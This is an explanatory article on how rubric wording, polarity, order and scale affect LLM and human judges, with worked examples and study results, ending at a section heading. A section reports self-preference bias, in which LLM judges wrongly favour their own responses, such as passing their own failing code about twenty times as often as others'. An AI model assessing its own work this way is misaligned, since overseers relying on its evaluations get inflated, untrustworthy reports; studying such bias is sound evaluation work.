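# How rubric wording affects human and LLM judges, and how model outputs can shape the rubrics that grade them

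## What a rubric is and how it produces a score

A rubric is a written set of criteria for scoring answers. The idea comes from education. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from that field, in which a rubric is a coherent set of criteria with descriptions of work at each level of performance. Researchers who evaluate large language models (LLMs) use the word more loosely and also call a plain list of yes/no requirements a rubric, although some education specialists would call it a checklist.

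Rubrics are useful for judgments that software cannot easily make, such as whether medical advice is sound or an essay is well organised. A rubric breaks such a judgment into smaller ones, called criteria. A person (the human rater) or a language model (the LLM judge) then applies the criteria to each response. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that define a rubric for LLMs: its criteria are explicit, organised, separable, and designed so that different evaluators can check each one and get the same result. Real criteria often fall short of the last property.

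### From a task to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to remove a tick. A rubric writer, who may be a person or a model, produces three criteria with points attached:

- +5: The response tells the user to grip the tick close to the skin with tweezers and pull it straight out.
- +3: The response lists symptoms to watch for in the following weeks.
- −4: The response recommends smothering the tick with petroleum jelly.

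The tested model describes the tweezers correctly, leaves out the symptoms, and adds that a thick layer of petroleum jelly also works. A judge reads the question, the response and the criteria, and marks each criterion "met" or "unmet". For a criterion with negative points, "met" means the response contains the fault.

The verdicts combine into a score by a formula that Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, give for rubrics of this type:

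S = (sum of points for criteria met) / (sum of positive points)

The denominator counts only the positive points, so a response that earns all of them and no penalties scores 1. The tick response earns 5 of a possible 8 points for the tweezers and loses 4 for the petroleum jelly, so it scores 1/8, or 12.5%. If the judge overlooks the petroleum jelly, that one error raises the score by 50 percentage points, to 5/8, or 62.5%.

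A wrong verdict changes the score by the criterion's points divided by the sum of positive points, which here is 4/8, or 50 percentage points. In a rubric with 40 positive points, the same mistake would change the score by 10 percentage points. A judge's misreading therefore changes the score most in short rubrics with a few heavily weighted criteria.

Scores can also fall below zero. A response that only recommends petroleum jelly gets −4/8, or −50%. Evaluators usually clip scores to the range from 0% to 100%, but they do it at different stages. HealthBench, for example, is a set of medical conversations with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips each response's HealthBench score, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) averages the scores first and clips the average. If two responses score 100%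 and −50%, clipping each score first gives a mean of 50%, while averaging first gives 25%.

Some rubrics have no penalties. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), every weight is zero or positive and the weights sum to 1. To fit the tick rubric into that scheme, the writer would have to reword the fault as a merit ("The response does not recommend smothering the tick with petroleum jelly"). With the same 5:3:4 proportions, the tick response would score 5/12, or about 42%, and a judge who missed the fault would raise it to 9/12, or 75%. So penalising a fault gives a different score from rewarding its absence, even when every verdict is correct.

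All of these are analytic rubrics, in which the judge evaluates each criterion separately. A holistic rubric asks the judge to consider everything together and give one overall judgment, such as a grade from 1 to 5 for the quality of the tick advice. Chen and colleagues also distinguish "atomic" rubrics, whose criteria are minimal yes/no propositions like the three above. Analytic rubrics more broadly can also include graded dimensions, such as "clarity, 1 to 5".

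An analytic rubric lets a reader see where a response lost points, but the total depends on the weights and on how the verdicts are added up. Dhole and colleagues point out that a weighted sum treats the criteria as independent, although real evaluation often involves prerequisites and overrides. For example, a doctor might think dangerous advice should cancel the credit for correct advice in the same answer, and a weighted sum can't express that rule directly.

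Evaluators must also decide whether to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for all the verdicts together, or to send each criterion separately. The software framework in *Autorubric* (2026) sends each criterion in a separate call to limit halo effects, in which a good or bad impression of one quality spreads to the others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran LLM judges both ways on nine sets of human-graded material, and their main conclusions held in either mode.

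### Framing and meaning

The judge can distort the score when interpreting the rubric's criteria. Dhole and colleagues give the example "appropriately recommends urgent care", which is easy to read but leaves the judge to decide what counts as appropriate. The tick rubric has the same weakness. Two careful readers could disagree about whether a response recommends petroleum jelly if it only remarks that some people use it, and the score would then depend on which of them graded it.

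A framing is a way of presenting a criterion that can change while its meaning stays the same. Word choice, layout and position in a list are all part of the framing. So is polarity, which is whether the criterion asks about the presence of something or its absence. Not every small edit is a change of framing, though, as some rewrites of the petroleum jelly criterion show:

| Rewritten criterion | Relation to the original | Correct verdict on the tick response |
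|---|---|---|
| "The response advises covering the tick in petroleum jelly to smother it." | Same meaning | Met, as before |
| "The response does not recommend smothering the tick with petroleum jelly." | Same content, opposite polarity | Unmet, where the original was met |
| "The response mentions petroleum jelly." | Broader meaning | Met, but a response that warns against it would also meet it |
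| "The response recommends burning the tick off." | Different meaning | Unmet |

When a criterion is negated, a consistent judge gives the opposite answer because its opinion of the response hasn't changed. A judge that answers "met" to both the original and the negated version contradicts itself. The inconsistency rate is the share of items on which this happens.

A stable judge should change its verdict when the meaning of what it reads changes, but not when only the framing does. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that audits judges by editing the rubric, the judge's instructions, the user's question or the response. Each edit is either "invariant", meaning the verdict should stay the same, or "directional", meaning it should change in a known way. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) makes a similar distinction for edits to responses. The judge should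 change its decision when a rewrite makes the response violate the rubric, but keep its score when only the blank lines and indentation change.

Whether an edit should change a response's score can depend on the rubric. In one audit by Hassell and colleagues, the rubric gave credit for depth, so a longer answer might deserve a different score. The planning model therefore left changes in response length out of the invariant tests.

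An evaluator needs both types of test, because a judge that always answered "met" would pass every invariance test and still be useless. *MAWILE* reports a milder case, in which a model's stability came with some insensitivity. On MT-Bench, where judges grade conversations from 1 to 10, the small model Gemma 3 4B changed its score on only 2.4–2.8% of meaning-preserving edits, against about 12% for the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But Gemma also detected only 47–53% of real degradations, against 65–69% for DeepSeek.

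Running the same judge twice on the same input is not enough to test whether wording affects its verdicts. When Gemma compared pairs of answers to search questions, its preference changed in under 1% of exact repeats and in 14–16% of meaning-preserving edits. An auditor still needs the repeats as a baseline, to avoid mistaking random variation for an effect of wording.

An LLM judge can largely fail to respond to a criterion's meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a sample of 1,000 HealthBench conversations by reversing the meaning of a criterion and leaving the response unchanged, so the verdict should have flipped every time. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, flipped its verdict in 16.8% of cases for responses written by one model and 32.2% for responses written by another. This judge is small and fairly old, and another small model wrote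 the reversed criteria. The researchers checked the reversals by hand, but imperfect ones may still explain some of the failures. Even with a generous allowance for that, the judge's verdict often did not depend on what the criterion meant.

### Measuring agreement

Since open-ended tasks have no answer key, researchers usually assess a judge by how often it agrees with people or with other judges. The raw percentage is misleading because it includes agreement by chance. If two judges each answer "met" on 90 of 100 criteria, they would agree on about 82 by chance, so agreement on 86 is barely better than random answering.

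Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two judges, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On graded scales, researchers often use a weighted version that treats scores of 1 and 5 as a worse disagreement than scores of 4 and 5.

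Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works with any number of raters and with missing scores. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. By a common convention, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8.

Kendall's tau compares how two raters rank responses, ignoring the scores themselves. Without ties, it is the number of pairs of responses that both raters put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Other versions adjust for ties. If a person gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5 while a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the two never assign the same score and kappa is negative, but tau is a perfect 1. Huynh and colleagues chose tau because LLM judges often use a narrower or shifted part of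 the scale compared with people. However, tau cannot reveal that a judge is uniformly too harsh.

None of these statistics measures correctness. Judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, and recent evidence suggests that this is common. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three LLM judges with "decision models", which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted verdict and no text. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the LLM judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For HelpSteer2, a collection of assistant replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between the judges and the labels. On the items where one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

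Some of that gap may come from noise in the human labels or from unwritten rating conventions that the raters shared, rather than from errors by the judges. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all the LLM judges scored responses lower on average than people did. Whichever side is right, measuring agreement among the judges would not have revealed the difference.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates how much independent evidence a panel of judges provides. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the panel provides about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. Their average correlation was 0.206, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

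Better judges still shared errors. Three frontier models from different companies were each 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The experiment does not identify why. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar lack of independence on a different task, inference between sentences, where a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as two independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. If every judge misread a rubric criterion in the same way, their agreement would be high even though their scores were wrong.

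### Rubrics written before and after the responses

Distortion can also enter earlier, when the rubric writer chooses the criteria. Here it matters whether the writer has seen any responses. A prompt-only rubric comes from the task alone. For example, *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) instructs a model to use only the user's prompt, sketch what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, and write four to seven checkable questions. A response-informed rubric is written, revised or filtered with model responses in view. The difference can be very small in practice. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has two versions of a rubric-writing prompt, one of which adds a sample response "for reference only". Human graders can also make a rubric response-informed without intending to, if their criteria shift as they read more answers (criteria drift).

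*RubricHub* (2026) argues that criteria written from the question alone tend to be generic or disconnected from what models produce, so its method bases criteria on model responses.

In the tick example, suppose the writer thought of petroleum jelly only after reading the tested model's answer, and then added the −4 criterion. The response scores 62.5% under the original rubric and 12.5% under the revised one. The new criterion is fair in itself, since petroleum jelly is bad advice. But a second model that recommends burning the tick off with a match would lose no points for it, because the writer did not read that model's answer. Testing the judge would not reveal this problem, because every verdict would be correct.

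How serious the problem is depends on whose responses the rubric writer saw. Sample answers from unrelated models may only help the writer anticipate common faults. Answers from one of the models being compared can bias the rubric for or against that model, most directly when the writer has read the same responses the rubric will grade.

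## How the wording of a criterion changes an LLM judge's verdict

### Questions about presence and absence

A simple way to test a judge's consistency is to ask a question in both polarities, such as "Is this text toxic?" and "Is this text non-toxic?". Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, put pairs like this to 14 LLM judges: four OpenAI models, six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and four of Meta's Llama 3 models. The pairs covered four tasks, and the last two columns give the share of pairs on which two of the judges contradicted themselves:

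| Task | Items | Positive question | Negated question | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1,000 | Is the answer truthful? | Is it not truthful? | 5.6% | 23.7% |
| Jailbreak detection | 300 | Did the response provide concrete guidance that would enable a prohibited goal? | Did it avoid such guidance? | 10.7% | 41.1% |
| Toxicity | 1,000 | Is the text toxic? | Is it non-toxic? | 2.1% | 7.4% |
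| Grammar | 1,000 | Is the text grammatically correct? | Is it grammatically incorrect? | 4.7% | 22.6% |

No judge was fully consistent. GPT-5-mini had the lowest average inconsistency rate, 5.69%, followed by GPT-5 at 5.77%. Llama 3.2 1B gave inconsistent verdicts on 66% of pairs and Qwen 2.5 3B on 60%, both above the 50% expected from random answers. Larger models were usually more consistent. One exception was Qwen 2.5 14B, which was inconsistent on 71% of the toxicity pairs, compared with 6% for the 7B model.

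Random variation explains little of this, at least for the one judge that Hwang and colleagues checked. They ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts, and its answers differed on 0.8% of items.

Requiring every judge to think step by step and write a one-sentence rationale did not prevent the contradictions either. In one jailbreak item, the prohibited goal was a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. GPT-5 answered "yes" when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, citing the response's specific design elements. It also answered "yes" when asked whether the response avoided such guidance, saying the description was only high-level.

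Some of the contradictions may come from the questions themselves, because "avoid" is not quite the negation of "provide". A careful reader could say that a response with a few vague hints neither provides concrete guidance nor altogether avoids guidance. This may partly explain why GPT-5 did worst on jailbreaks. The grammar questions leave less room for a middle position, but GPT-5 still contradicted itself on 4.7% of them.

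The newest judges in the experiment, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, date from August 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same test on the main models of 2026. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), in which GPT-5.6 Luna graded a smaller model's answers to negated questions. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 96% of the time (kappa 0.92), which a judge that often misread negation would struggle to do. But the negation was in the questions, and the study did not reverse the grading criteria, so the result can't replace a polarity test.

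### Leaning towards yes or no

An inconsistency rate doesn't tell an evaluator how far the wording will move a reported result. Suppose a judge answers both toxicity questions about each of 1,000 texts:

| | "Non-toxic?" Yes | "Non-toxic?" No |
|---|---|---|
| "Toxic?" Yes | 40 | 470 |
| "Toxic?" No | 470 | 20 |

The judge contradicts itself on 40 + 20 = 60 texts, so its inconsistency rate is 6%. An evaluator who asks only the first question counts 470 + 40 = 510 texts as toxic, or 51%. One who asks only the second counts the "no" answers, 470 + 20 = 490, or 49%. The reported toxicity rate moves by just 2 percentage points, because the two kinds of error pull it in opposite directions:

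inconsistency rate = (share answered yes to both) + (share answered no to both)

shift in the reported rate = (share answered yes to both) − (share answered no to both)

If 30 of the 60 contradictions were "yes" to both questions and 30 were "no" to both, the toxicity rate would be 50% under either question. If all 60 were "yes" to both, it would be 53% under one question and 47% under the other.

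Which figure matters depends on how the evaluator uses the verdicts. If the evaluator publishes a toxicity rate for a whole dataset, the shift matters most. The inconsistency rate matters more if the evaluator deletes every text that the judge calls toxic, because the wording of the question determines whether each of 60 texts is deleted, even when the overall rate stays the same. It also matters more for a short rubric, where one changed verdict can change a response's score substantially.

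Hwang and colleagues measure acquiescence as the average share of "yes" answers across the two questions, minus 50%. This is half the shift, so the judge in the example scores +1 percentage point. All four Llama models leaned towards "yes", by 0.2 to 2.4 points, and all four OpenAI models leaned towards "no", by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Some Qwen models leaned towards "yes" and others towards "no". Qwen 2.5 3B was the most extreme, at −18.2 points, and often answered "no" to both questions.

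GPT-5's lean of −1.4 points means that the positive questions produced a rate about 2.8 points lower than the negated ones, averaged over the four tasks and weighted by number of items. Its inconsistency rate, weighted the same way, was about 4.7%. Together, these figures imply that GPT-5 answered "no" to both questions on roughly 3.7% of items and "yes" to both on 1%. Most of its contradictions were therefore double "no" answers, so few of them cancelled out in the average.

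A judge with a small average lean can still be very poor. Llama 3.2 1B leaned by only 0.2 points but contradicted itself on two thirds of pairs. Its errors may have cancelled within each task, or it may have leaned towards "yes" in some tasks and "no" in others. The task also affected the lean. After Hwang and colleagues subtracted each model's overall lean, judges tended towards "yes" on grammar and toxicity and towards "no" on jailbreaks and truthfulness.

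"Acquiescence" is a slightly misleading name for these leanings, since it comes from research on people, who tend to agree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". It describes an earlier experiment by Braun (2025), with 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts, in which LLMs leaned towards "no" in English. To counter such leanings, the benchmark computes accuracy separately for items whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and reports the lower figure. A model that always answers "yes" therefore gets 0%, rather than the 50% it would get if the two accuracies were averaged.

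The lean can also come from the judge's instructions, which often include a few worked examples with verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge that saw a single example with a "yes" verdict accepted about 5 percentage points more answers on one set of questions than a judge that saw a single "no" example. Examples skewed towards "no" didn't make the judge unduly strict, but this result comes from only one such set of examples for each of two datasets.

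### Tone and paraphrase

Pol and Xie (2025), in *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, tested how a rubric's tone affects LLMs' essay scoring. They used ten expert-graded essays from the Advanced Placement US History exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the essays with the official rubric, a version in affirming language, and a version that focused on deficits.

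The official wording matched the human scores best, with about 74% exact agreement. On a scale from 0 to 6, the models' scores averaged 0.2 points above the human scores under the affirming version and 1.2 points below them under the deficit version.

Pol and Xie report that the deficit wording led Gemini to lower the scores of mid-range essays 299% more often than GPT-4o did, but with only ten essays in total, that percentage can only describe a handful of scores. The rewording may also have changed the rubric's meaning. Pol and Xie used a text-similarity model to screen their rewrites and kept those with a similarity of at least 0.95. Such a score shows that two rubrics cover the same topics, but it may not reveal that one is stricter. For instance, if "explains the historical context" became "fails to explain the historical context fully", a judge that gave lower scores under the second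 wording would be reading it correctly.

Newer LLM judges still react to tone, at least in the answers they read. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) showed pairs of answers to judges that included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, sometimes with one answer rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The order of the answers, which is known to sway older models, hardly affected the 2026 judges, but emotional tone affected them no less than it did the judges of 2024. However, the model that rewrote the answers may also have made them less clear. The experiment also did not vary the judging criteria, so its results only suggest that a rubric's tone might matter too.

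The judge's general instructions can also change its verdict. In Yagubyan (2026), *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models compared pairs of answers under two prompts that were meant to be equivalent. One began by telling the model it was an impartial judge, and the other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator. Each model judged the answers to ten questions 20 times under each prompt. In 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question, the answer that won the majority of trials changed with the prompt.

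That 25% is hard to generalise for three reasons. First, Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, where small influences can change the result. Second, one prompt also included step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than phrasing. Third, the judges were inconsistent. When Yagubyan repeated an identical comparison 50 times, shuffling the order of the answers, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. Majorities vary less than single verdicts, and Yagubyan estimates that the majority winner after 20 trials matches the winner after 50 about 97% of the time. Chance might therefore explain one or two of the five changes, but probably not all of them.

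Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made much smaller edits to existing judge prompts. They produced three variants of each prompt: one with typing errors in five words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Seven judges then scored the same material using the original prompt and each variant.

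To separate the effect of the prompt from the quality of the responses, Choi and colleagues borrowed a model from exam design:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

θ is the underlying quality of a response. The threshold β_k is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or higher, and α describes how sharply the judge distinguishes responses above the threshold from those below it. Each version of the prompt has its own α and thresholds, but a response's θ is the same under every version. If the judge is stable, responses that share a score should be about equally similar in quality under each version. To test this, the researchers measured the spread of θ among responses with the same score under each version. They then calculated how much the spread varied between versions using C_V, the standard deviation of the four spreads divided by their mean. They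 treat values below 0.1 as acceptable.

No judge had a C_V below 0.1 on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, C_V was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The criterion could matter as much as the model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated assistant replies, its C_V was 0.03 for helpfulness and 1.08 for complexity, so a judge that passes a stability check on one criterion can fail it on another.

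C_V could entirely miss a uniform drop in scores, though, like the one Pol and Xie describe. If a synonym made a judge score every response one point lower, the same responses would still share a score and C_V would stay at zero.

Choi and colleagues also looked for ways to make the judges' scores vary less, using five criteria for dialogue quality. More detailed instructions usually helped. For GPT-4o, they reduced the C_V for naturalness from 0.28 to 0.10, and adding a request to reason step by step reduced it to 0.01. But adding the same request to the detailed instructions for GPT-4o-mini raised C_V on all five criteria.

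### When the meaning changes and the verdict does not

The opposite failure is a judge that keeps its verdict when the criterion has come to mean something else. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct usually did this when Bagaria and colleagues reversed HealthBench criteria. Yet in the tests by Hwang and colleagues, the same model contradicted itself on an average of only 17% of pairs. It can evidently handle simple negation most of the time. Something about the HealthBench test was much harder, and the way the verdicts failed to change offers a clue:

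| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Responses by Gemma | Responses by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Changed, as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Unmet both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Met both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

In nearly all the failures, the judge answered "unmet" both times. The judge may tend to answer "unmet" to any long medical criterion, or the reversed criteria may not have been exact negations. For example, the exact negation of "tells the user to remove the tick with tweezers" is "does not tell the user to remove the tick with tweezers", and every response meets one or the other. A more natural reversal is "tells the user not to use tweezers". A response that never mentions tweezers meets neither the original criterion nor this reversal, so "unmet" is the correct answer to both.

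Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversals by hand but don't report how many were exact negations. We can't separate the two explanations from the counts alone, so the 16.8% and 32.2% are best read as lower bounds on how often the judge responded correctly.

A companion experiment avoids this difficulty by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the response. The small model Mistral-7B wrote one response meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it, and the Qwen judge assessed each separately. Of 493 valid pairs, the judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% and both wrong in 17.8%. It judged the criterion met by both responses in 21.7% and by neither in 22.7%. Coin tosses would put about 25% of pairs in each group, so the judge did only modestly better than chance. The judge often seems to have missed what a criterion required, and this result is stronger evidence of that than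 the reversed criteria, although Mistral may have written some responses badly.

Bagaria and colleagues describe another problem, which they call rubric artifacts. They trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the response. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria, was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the responses. Guessing would give 50%. Criteria that the judge marked as unmet tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "fail" and "not". The researchers argue that a verdict should not be predictable from the rubric text alone, because it should also depend on the response.

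Predictable verdicts don't by themselves show that a judge relies too heavily on a criterion's wording, because even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from it. For example, most chatbots don't tell people to burn ticks off, so a criterion describing this fault will usually be unmet. Long criteria with several requirements are also harder to satisfy. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty could explain the pattern, and they ran the reversal tests for that reason. Training the same classifier on doctors' verdicts would be one way to settle the question. If the wording predicted the judge's verdicts much better than the doctors', the judge would probably be relying on it too heavily.

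### Penalties and self-preference

Criteria with negative points introduce another kind of polarity. The correct verdict on "recommends smothering the tick with petroleum jelly" is "met" when the response makes this mistake, although "met" sounds like praise. Developers evidently expect judges to get this wrong, because they write instructions to prevent it. The default prompt in *Autorubric* labels each criterion as positive or negative and defines "met" as the presence of whatever the criterion describes. In an example from HealthBench's judge prompt, a chatbot correctly says smoking is harmful, so the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information" is unmet even though the answer is good.

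Some negative criteria in the legal benchmark *LexRubric* (2026) are harder to judge because they also mention what a good response would do. The instructions tell the judge to treat this part only as background and to base its verdict on whether the fault is present. A rubric writer could avoid the problem by describing only the fault.

Penalties may also make a judge slightly more lenient towards its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge responses written by themselves and by one another. A judge might be generous to everyone, so the researchers compare its generosity to itself with its generosity to unrelated models:

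self-preference ratio = (rate of wrongly favourable verdicts on the judge's own responses) / (average rate on responses by models from other families)

The rates cover only cases where the judge could wrongly favour a response, such as when the response fails to meet a requirement. On HealthBench, GPT-5 wrongly favoured its own responses in 8.3% of such cases and those of unrelated models in 5.4%, a ratio of 1.54, where 1 means no self-preference.

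Clear-cut criteria did not remove the bias. On programming problems where each criterion was a software test that the code either passed or failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed failing code 38% of the time when the code was its own and 1.9% of the time when it was another model's, a ratio of about 20. The ratio stayed high when Pombal and colleagues compared code that was about equally hard to judge. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it again when checking the code, so the high ratio need not mean that the model favours itself in the ordinary sense.

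HealthBench has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges from different families as the reference. They calculated how much each judge's score for each model differed from the reference score, then subtracted the judge's average difference to account for general leniency. On this measure, the small model Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by nearly 11 points out of 100, GPT-5 by 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5. Some judges lowered their own scores, including Gemma 3 12B, which took off 2 points. An advantage of 4 or 5 points could change the order of closely matched models on a leaderboard.

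Only a small part of this self-preference has to do with penalties. Pombal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 212,000 HealthBench verdicts to see which kinds of criteria went with more self-preference. For a penalty criterion, a favourable mistake means overlooking a real fault. Penalty criteria multiplied the extra odds of such a mistake on the judge's own response by 1.084 (95% interval about 1.01 to 1.16), which would raise a 10% chance to about 10.8%. The subject of the criterion mattered more, with multipliers of 2.15 for emergency referrals and 6.5 for communication, although the interval for communication was extremely wide.

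The researchers caution that their method tends to make the intervals too narrow, so an interval that begins at 1.01 may not exclude zero effect. The analysis also compared different criteria rather than two wordings of the same criterion. HealthBench's penalty criteria may describe faults that are harder to spot, such as an omission or a misleading emphasis, and judges may be especially likely to miss these in their own writing. To isolate the effect of polarity, researchers would have to word each criterion both as a merit and as a penalty, then have each judge apply both versions to its own responses.

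## How order, scale and surrounding information change an LLM judge's score

### Position bias with a single response

An LLM judge's score can change even when the wording of every criterion stays the same. One cause is position bias, which researchers first studied in judges that compare two responses and favour the first or the second. Position bias can also affect a judge that scores a single response. As Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, such a judge often picks the best fit from a list of score levels with descriptions. This makes scoring like answering a multiple-choice question, and the judge can favour options near the start or end of the list.

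The bias is hard to see in ordinary scores. If a judge picks the last level on a list from 1 to 5 for 40% of responses, it may favour the last position, or the responses may simply be good. To separate these explanations, Xu and colleagues had each judge score every response ten times, with the levels in a different order each time:

- Five orders rotate the ascending list: 1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1, 3-4-5-1-2, and so on.
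- Five orders rotate the descending list: 5-4-3-2-1, 4-3-2-1-5, 3-2-1-5-4, and so on.

Across the ten orders, each score appears exactly twice in each position. If a judge gives a response a 4 regardless of the order, its ten picks fall twice in each of the five positions. So an unbiased judge picks each position 20% of the time, however good or bad the responses are, and any consistent departure from 20% is position bias. Xu and colleagues call this method balanced permutation.

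They tested six open-weight judges. The table shows how often each one picked the first and last positions on two datasets, SummEval (summaries of news articles) and HANNA (short stories):

| Judge | SummEval: first | SummEval: last | HANNA: first | HANNA: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 21.6% | 21.2% |
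| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 17.4% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 21.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 13.9% | 29.3% |

Gemma-3-27B picked the last option more than twice as often as the first, while GPT-OSS-20B favored the first. When scores are listed in the usual ascending order, these biases would tend to raise Gemma's scores and lower GPT-OSS-20B's. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no bias. The experiment did not include the leading closed models.

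Averaging the ten scores cancels much of the bias, because each option on the scale appears in the favoured position equally often. Compared with ten runs in one fixed order, averaging over the balanced orders detectably improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.083. Ten random orders worked about as well as the balanced set, and three balanced orders achieved 70% of the gain from ten. Repeating a single order ten times achieved only 8% of that gain, so most of the benefit comes from varying the order.

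Instructions were much less effective. Telling the judge to ignore the order weakened the bias by about 1%, and asking it to check each level step by step weakened it by 8%. Adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, weakened it by 34%. Describing the levels in prose made the bias 21% stronger, so the list format is not the cause.

### Labels, direction and range

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics that list scores in the usual ascending order with rubrics that list them in descending or random order. On BiGGen Bench, a varied set of tasks with their own scoring guides, descending order changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of those from the small model Qwen3-8B, usually by one point. Random order changed 23% and 35%. Replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with letter grades changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores, and replacing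 them with Roman numerals changed 17%.

The researchers recommend trying unconventional formats because some brought scores closer to human ratings, but the gains were small and depended on the model. Descending order raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench from 0.567 to 0.584, while Roman numerals lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.509 to 0.481. An evaluator would have to test a format on the specific judge before relying on it.

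The percentages of changed scores also include random variation, since a judge can give different scores to the same prompt even at settings meant to prevent this. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, measured that variation separately. They had seven judges score responses twice with a normal scale and once with a reversed one, in which "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". On a five-point scale, subtracting a reversed score from 6 converts it back. They then calculated:

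excess disagreement = (agreement between the two normal runs) − (agreement between a normal run and the converted reversed run)

Without this correction, judges that differ greatly in their sensitivity to a reversed scale can look alike. On SummEval, normal and reversed scores agreed 80.8% of the time for Gemma-4-31B and 81.9% for gpt-5.4. But on exact repeats, Gemma's scores agreed 97.7% of the time, compared with 86.2% for gpt-5.4. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points for Gemma and only about 4 for gpt-5.4.

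The excess was more than 2 percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. The largest was 33 points, for Gemma on a ten-point scale. Few evaluators would give an excellent answer a 1, so these figures don't estimate the error in ordinary scores. But they show that a judge's choice depends on both a description and the number attached to it.

The numeric range also affects scores, especially on subjective tasks. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. They rescaled the scores and compared them using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scores are identical and falls when they differ in order or level. The correlation between a judge's scores on the three scales averaged 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for open-ended chat answers.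 Some of the gap may be random variation, because the judges ran at a setting that allows it and the comparison has no baseline from repeating the same prompt on the same scale.

Scores on the 0–5 scale correlated most strongly with the average scores of twelve human raters, at 0.853, compared with 0.840 for 0–100 and 0.805 for 0–10. On the chat answers, however, 0–10 did best, although that comparison used only 25 items.

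### The number of levels and clustering at the top

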